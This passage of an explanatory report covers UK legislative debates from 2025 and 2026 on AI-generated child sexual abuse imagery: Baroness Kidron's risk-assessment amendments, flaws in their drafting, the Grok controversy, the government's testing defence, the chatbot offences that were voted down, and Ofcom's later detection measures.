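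Prosecutors cannot use section 46A against anything a person did before it came into force in late August 2026. For earlier conduct, police must rely on older offences, chiefly those covering the images themselves.

Possession continues for as long as someone keeps a file. Before the Act's pornography offences began on 6 November, the UK government warned people to delete any images they already had. On the same reasoning, a man who built a model for generating abuse imagery in 2025 could not be convicted of making it under section 46A, but he would commit the offence if he still had it on the day the law took effect.

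## Kidron's proposal that AI services must assess the risk

Kidron welcomed the image-generator offence when the Crime and Policing Bill reached the Lords in October 2025, but she told peers that "a gap remains". The offence covered tools made or adapted to generate abuse imagery, but not general-purpose models that could produce it because their developers had not tested them or given them adequate safeguards. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, she wanted the law to require developers to assess whether and how people could misuse their systems for this purpose.

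One of her examples was Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. The BBC reported in June 2023 that people were using it to make CSAM, and Stanford researchers later found that its training data contained CSAM. Nobody had built Stable Diffusion for abuse, so the new offence would almost certainly not apply to its developer.

By March 2026 Kidron was blaming the government for the gap. She said ministers had narrowed her original amendment to cover only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child sexual abuse. She exaggerated, because the offence does not require an exclusive purpose and also covers services. But she was right that her 2024 text could have covered general-purpose models and the government's did not.

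### Amendments 266 and 209

Kidron moved Amendment 266 on 27 November 2025. It required providers of online services to assess how likely people were to use their service to create child sexual abuse images, or to facilitate their creation. A provider that found a risk and was already subject to the Online Safety Act had to report it to Ofcom and agree steps to reduce it. A provider that found a risk but was not subject to the Act had to agree the steps with the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime.

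Ofcom could use its existing enforcement powers against a provider that refused to agree steps or failed to carry them out. A provider not covered by the Online Safety Act would commit an offence by doing the same. The NCA could then impose a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of the provider's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and could impose another if the offence continued.

Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, said the amendment would place "unmanageable and unnecessary" burdens on the NCA and Ofcom. He said it would also duplicate the Online Safety Act and so create legal uncertainty. Kidron replied that officials had given the same reasons, including the capacity of the two bodies, for keeping the image-generator offence out of two earlier bills (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Amendment 266 was not added to the bill, and she promised to return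 to the subject.

She did so on 2 March 2026 with Amendment 209, which kept the same structure but added deadlines. Under the text in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a provider that identified a risk had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the NCA and 14 days to agree to steps to reduce it. The NCA could consult Ofcom about its part of the work.

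### Problems with the drafting

Both amendments applied to anyone providing an online service and gave "a generative AI large language model" as an example. A large language model is a model, not a service, and it chiefly produces text. Many image generators are not language models, but the words "including but not limited to" kept online image generators within the duty. Neither amendment defined "online service", so the duty could also have applied to search engines, file hosts and messaging apps, which offenders might use to help make an image.

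The text might also not have covered Kidron's own example. A company that releases a model as a file for people to run on their own computers arguably provides an online service only while it hosts the download, if at all.

More seriously, the penalties applied only to providers that failed to agree or carry out steps, and a provider needed to agree steps only "if a risk is identified". The amendment set no penalty for a provider that did no assessment, or did a careless one and found nothing. A negligent company might therefore have avoided having to report within two days and negotiate with a regulator, as a conscientious one would have had to. Ofcom could still have used its existing powers against companies under the Online Safety Act, but the amendment gave the NCA no equivalent powers.

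The timing was unclear too. Kidron told peers that the amendment would require mitigation within 14 days, but the text could mean that a provider had 14 days to agree a plan. Lord Clement-Jones said that providers would have to check their models before releasing them to the public, but the text did not specify when the assessment had to take place or prohibit anyone from releasing a model that had failed the assessment.

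Kidron offered to redraft the amendment for Third Reading, the bill's last stage in the Lords, if the government objected only to the wording.

### Grok and the debate of March 2026

A few weeks before the debate, there had been a public outcry over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. People had used it to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Kidron cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 of the images featured children. She said the risk had been public since July 2025. She also said Ofcom had announced the week before that it could not enforce the law against Grok and would instead take action against X for distributing the images.

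Grok illustrated the gap well because it is a general-purpose system, which the image-generator offence would be unlikely to cover. It is weaker evidence that a duty to assess risk would have prevented the harm. If Kidron was right about the July warning, the company had months to act on a known risk, and no regulator made it do so. That supports her rules on mitigation and enforcement more than her rule on assessment.

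Kidron argued that Parliament should act at once because ministers and officials had not told her clearly which AI services the Online Safety Act covered. She also doubted that Ofcom could require services to reduce risks quickly, and objected to the government's plan to settle the details later in regulations.

Her supporters made further arguments, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, said that purpose-made generators were only "the tip of the iceberg". Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, wanted assessments to include audits of training data and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's safeguards. Lord Pannick, a barrister, said that a legal duty to assess risk would help parents who sued a company for damages. Clement-Jones argued that the Online Safety Act's categories of "search" and "user-to-user" services did not properly fit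 systems that generate content themselves.

Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, supported preventive duties in principle but asked what standard assessments would have to meet, whether there would be official guidance, and what would happen if a company's assessment was superficial. Kidron answered that Parliament usually creates the duty and leaves the guidance to Ofcom and the government. This was a reasonable answer to the question about standards, but the amendment contained no penalty, and guidance could not have added one.

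Hanson repeated his earlier objections and said police resources were best spent on protecting children and arresting offenders, but he conceded that the bill did not yet do enough. That afternoon the government had tabled a power to extend the Online Safety Act to unregulated generative AI services "such as chatbots". He said this would oblige providers to assess the risk of illegal material, including CSAM, and protect users from it. Kidron said officials had told her the same day that the policy was for chatbots only. She had offered to back down if Hanson could confirm that the law or the new power covered what her amendment did, but he asked her to withdraw it and study the power first.

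The Lords rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that Labour peers cast 139 of the votes against. Eleven Conservatives voted for the amendment and none voted against. It needed 25 more votes in favour to pass, so the Conservative peers who did not vote could have changed the result.

Later that day, Kidron complained that the government's nudification offence also depended too heavily on intention. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents and that regulation was sometimes the better tool. Kidron said that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Levitt's argument was a good one against widening the criminal offence but a weak one against Amendment 209, which mainly imposed a regulatory duty.

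### The government's testing defence

The most direct way to test whether a model will produce abuse imagery is to prompt it for some. If it produces any, the tester has made an illegal image, so a developer could commit a serious offence by checking its safeguards. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for making an image when this is necessary to prevent crime, but a company that relied on it would be asking its staff to risk prosecution.

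On 12 November 2025, two weeks before the debate on Amendment 266, the government announced a "testing defence" to remove this obstacle. It would protect organisations that ministers had authorised, such as AI developers and child-safety bodies like the IWF. The government said experts would help design safeguards to stop illegal images leaking and to protect testers' wellbeing. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the defence would also let organisations check models' protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

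A company needs authorisation from the Secretary of State to use the defence, but it does not have to apply. Kidron supported the defence because neither a company nor a regulator should commit a crime by testing, but she called it "permission, not obligation". The children's charity NSPCC had made the same criticism when the government announced the defence, and asked for developers to have a duty to use it.

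Suppose a company is about to launch a website that generates images from written instructions, and the Online Safety Act does not already cover the site.

| Question | Testing defence only | Testing defence and Amendment 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess the risk of abuse imagery? | No | Yes, but with no stated penalty for failing to |
| Can staff try to generate such imagery as a test? | Yes, if authorised | Yes, if authorised |
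| Must the company report a risk it finds? | No | Yes, to the NCA within two working days |
| Must it reduce the risk? | No | Yes, through steps agreed with the NCA |
| What is the maximum penalty for refusing? | None | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The two measures would have worked better together. With only the defence, a company could have tested its model, discovered that it produced abuse imagery and launched it anyway. The duty alone would have required the company to assess the risk without legal protection for running the most informative test, so it might have relied on examining its training data and filters instead.

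### The chatbot amendments

On 18 March 2026 Kidron moved a set of amendments on AI chatbots. One of them, Amendment 422D, would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or threatening national security or public safety. Supplying a chatbot that had not been assessed for this risk would also have been an offence. A provider that identified the risk would have had to take steps against it before making the chatbot public. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

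This text avoided two of the faults in Amendment 209 by punishing a failure to assess and requiring mitigation before release. But it was much harsher, because it did not require intention or carelessness. A developer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still have been guilty if the chatbot produced prohibited content.

RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the Lords approved the chatbot amendments. The same day, they also voted 83 to 64 for the government's alternative, Amendment 429B, which let ministers amend the Online Safety Act through regulations.

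Kidron accepted that the government's wording was very broad, covering any internet service "capable" of generating AI content, and said this would make Amendment 209 "entirely unnecessary". However, officials had told her that ministers intended to narrow the scope in the regulations, and that they could not guarantee generative AI in general would be included. She therefore objected to how ministers planned to use the power, although they could still use it to do most of what she wanted.

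She and her allies also distrusted regulations as a way of making law. Russell, who had served on the committee that examines them, called the quality of many "lamentable" and said that they often arrived without an impact assessment (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Hanson replied that the Lords could reject the regulations. Peers rarely do so, however, and they normally cannot amend them.

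The House of Commons then rejected Kidron's chatbot amendments. The government instead offered to report by the end of the year on what it had or had not done, which she called "process not action". On 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115. Forty-six Conservatives voted with her, up from 11 on Amendment 209, according to UK Parliament. The vote ended her attempt to put the chatbot offences into the bill and left the government's power as the main route to new duties.

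### What has happened since

The government's next large online safety package focused on children's access to services. In June 2026 it announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s. In *June progress statement*, the technology secretary, Kendall (2026), told Ofcom that the consultation behind the package had received more than 116,000 responses.

Ofcom's work has mainly concerned the detection and removal of illegal images. In May it decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching, which compares files with a database of known images, to find intimate images shared without consent. On 16 November it announced stronger measures on CSAM in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

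The November measures require pornography sites to use hash matching for CSAM. Large platforms must also look for abuse images that are not in any database, though only in content that users share publicly. The second measure matters more for newly generated imagery, which hash matching misses. Platforms that host users' content must permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children, with some exceptions, such as for victims. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the measures would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

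None of this requires an AI developer to test a model before releasing it. Online platforms already had to assess the risk of CSAM appearing on their sites, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*. The new measures should help platforms find it sooner, but they can detect an image only after someone has made and shared it.

The IWF welcomed the measures, which its evidence had helped to shape. Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, was particularly pleased that services would have to act against previously unknown CSAM, but said there was "more work to be done" (DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026)). Her comments covered detection and encrypted services but not compulsory testing of AI models.

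During the bill's passage, Kidron also called for compulsory risk assessments that covered general-purpose AI, with a deadline for companies to deal with the risks they found. In March she backed a proposal to fine services for every 24 hours they left up an intimate image shared without consent. In April she told Hanson that his planned regulations still provided no enforcement or redress, and gave parents and children nowhere to go for help.
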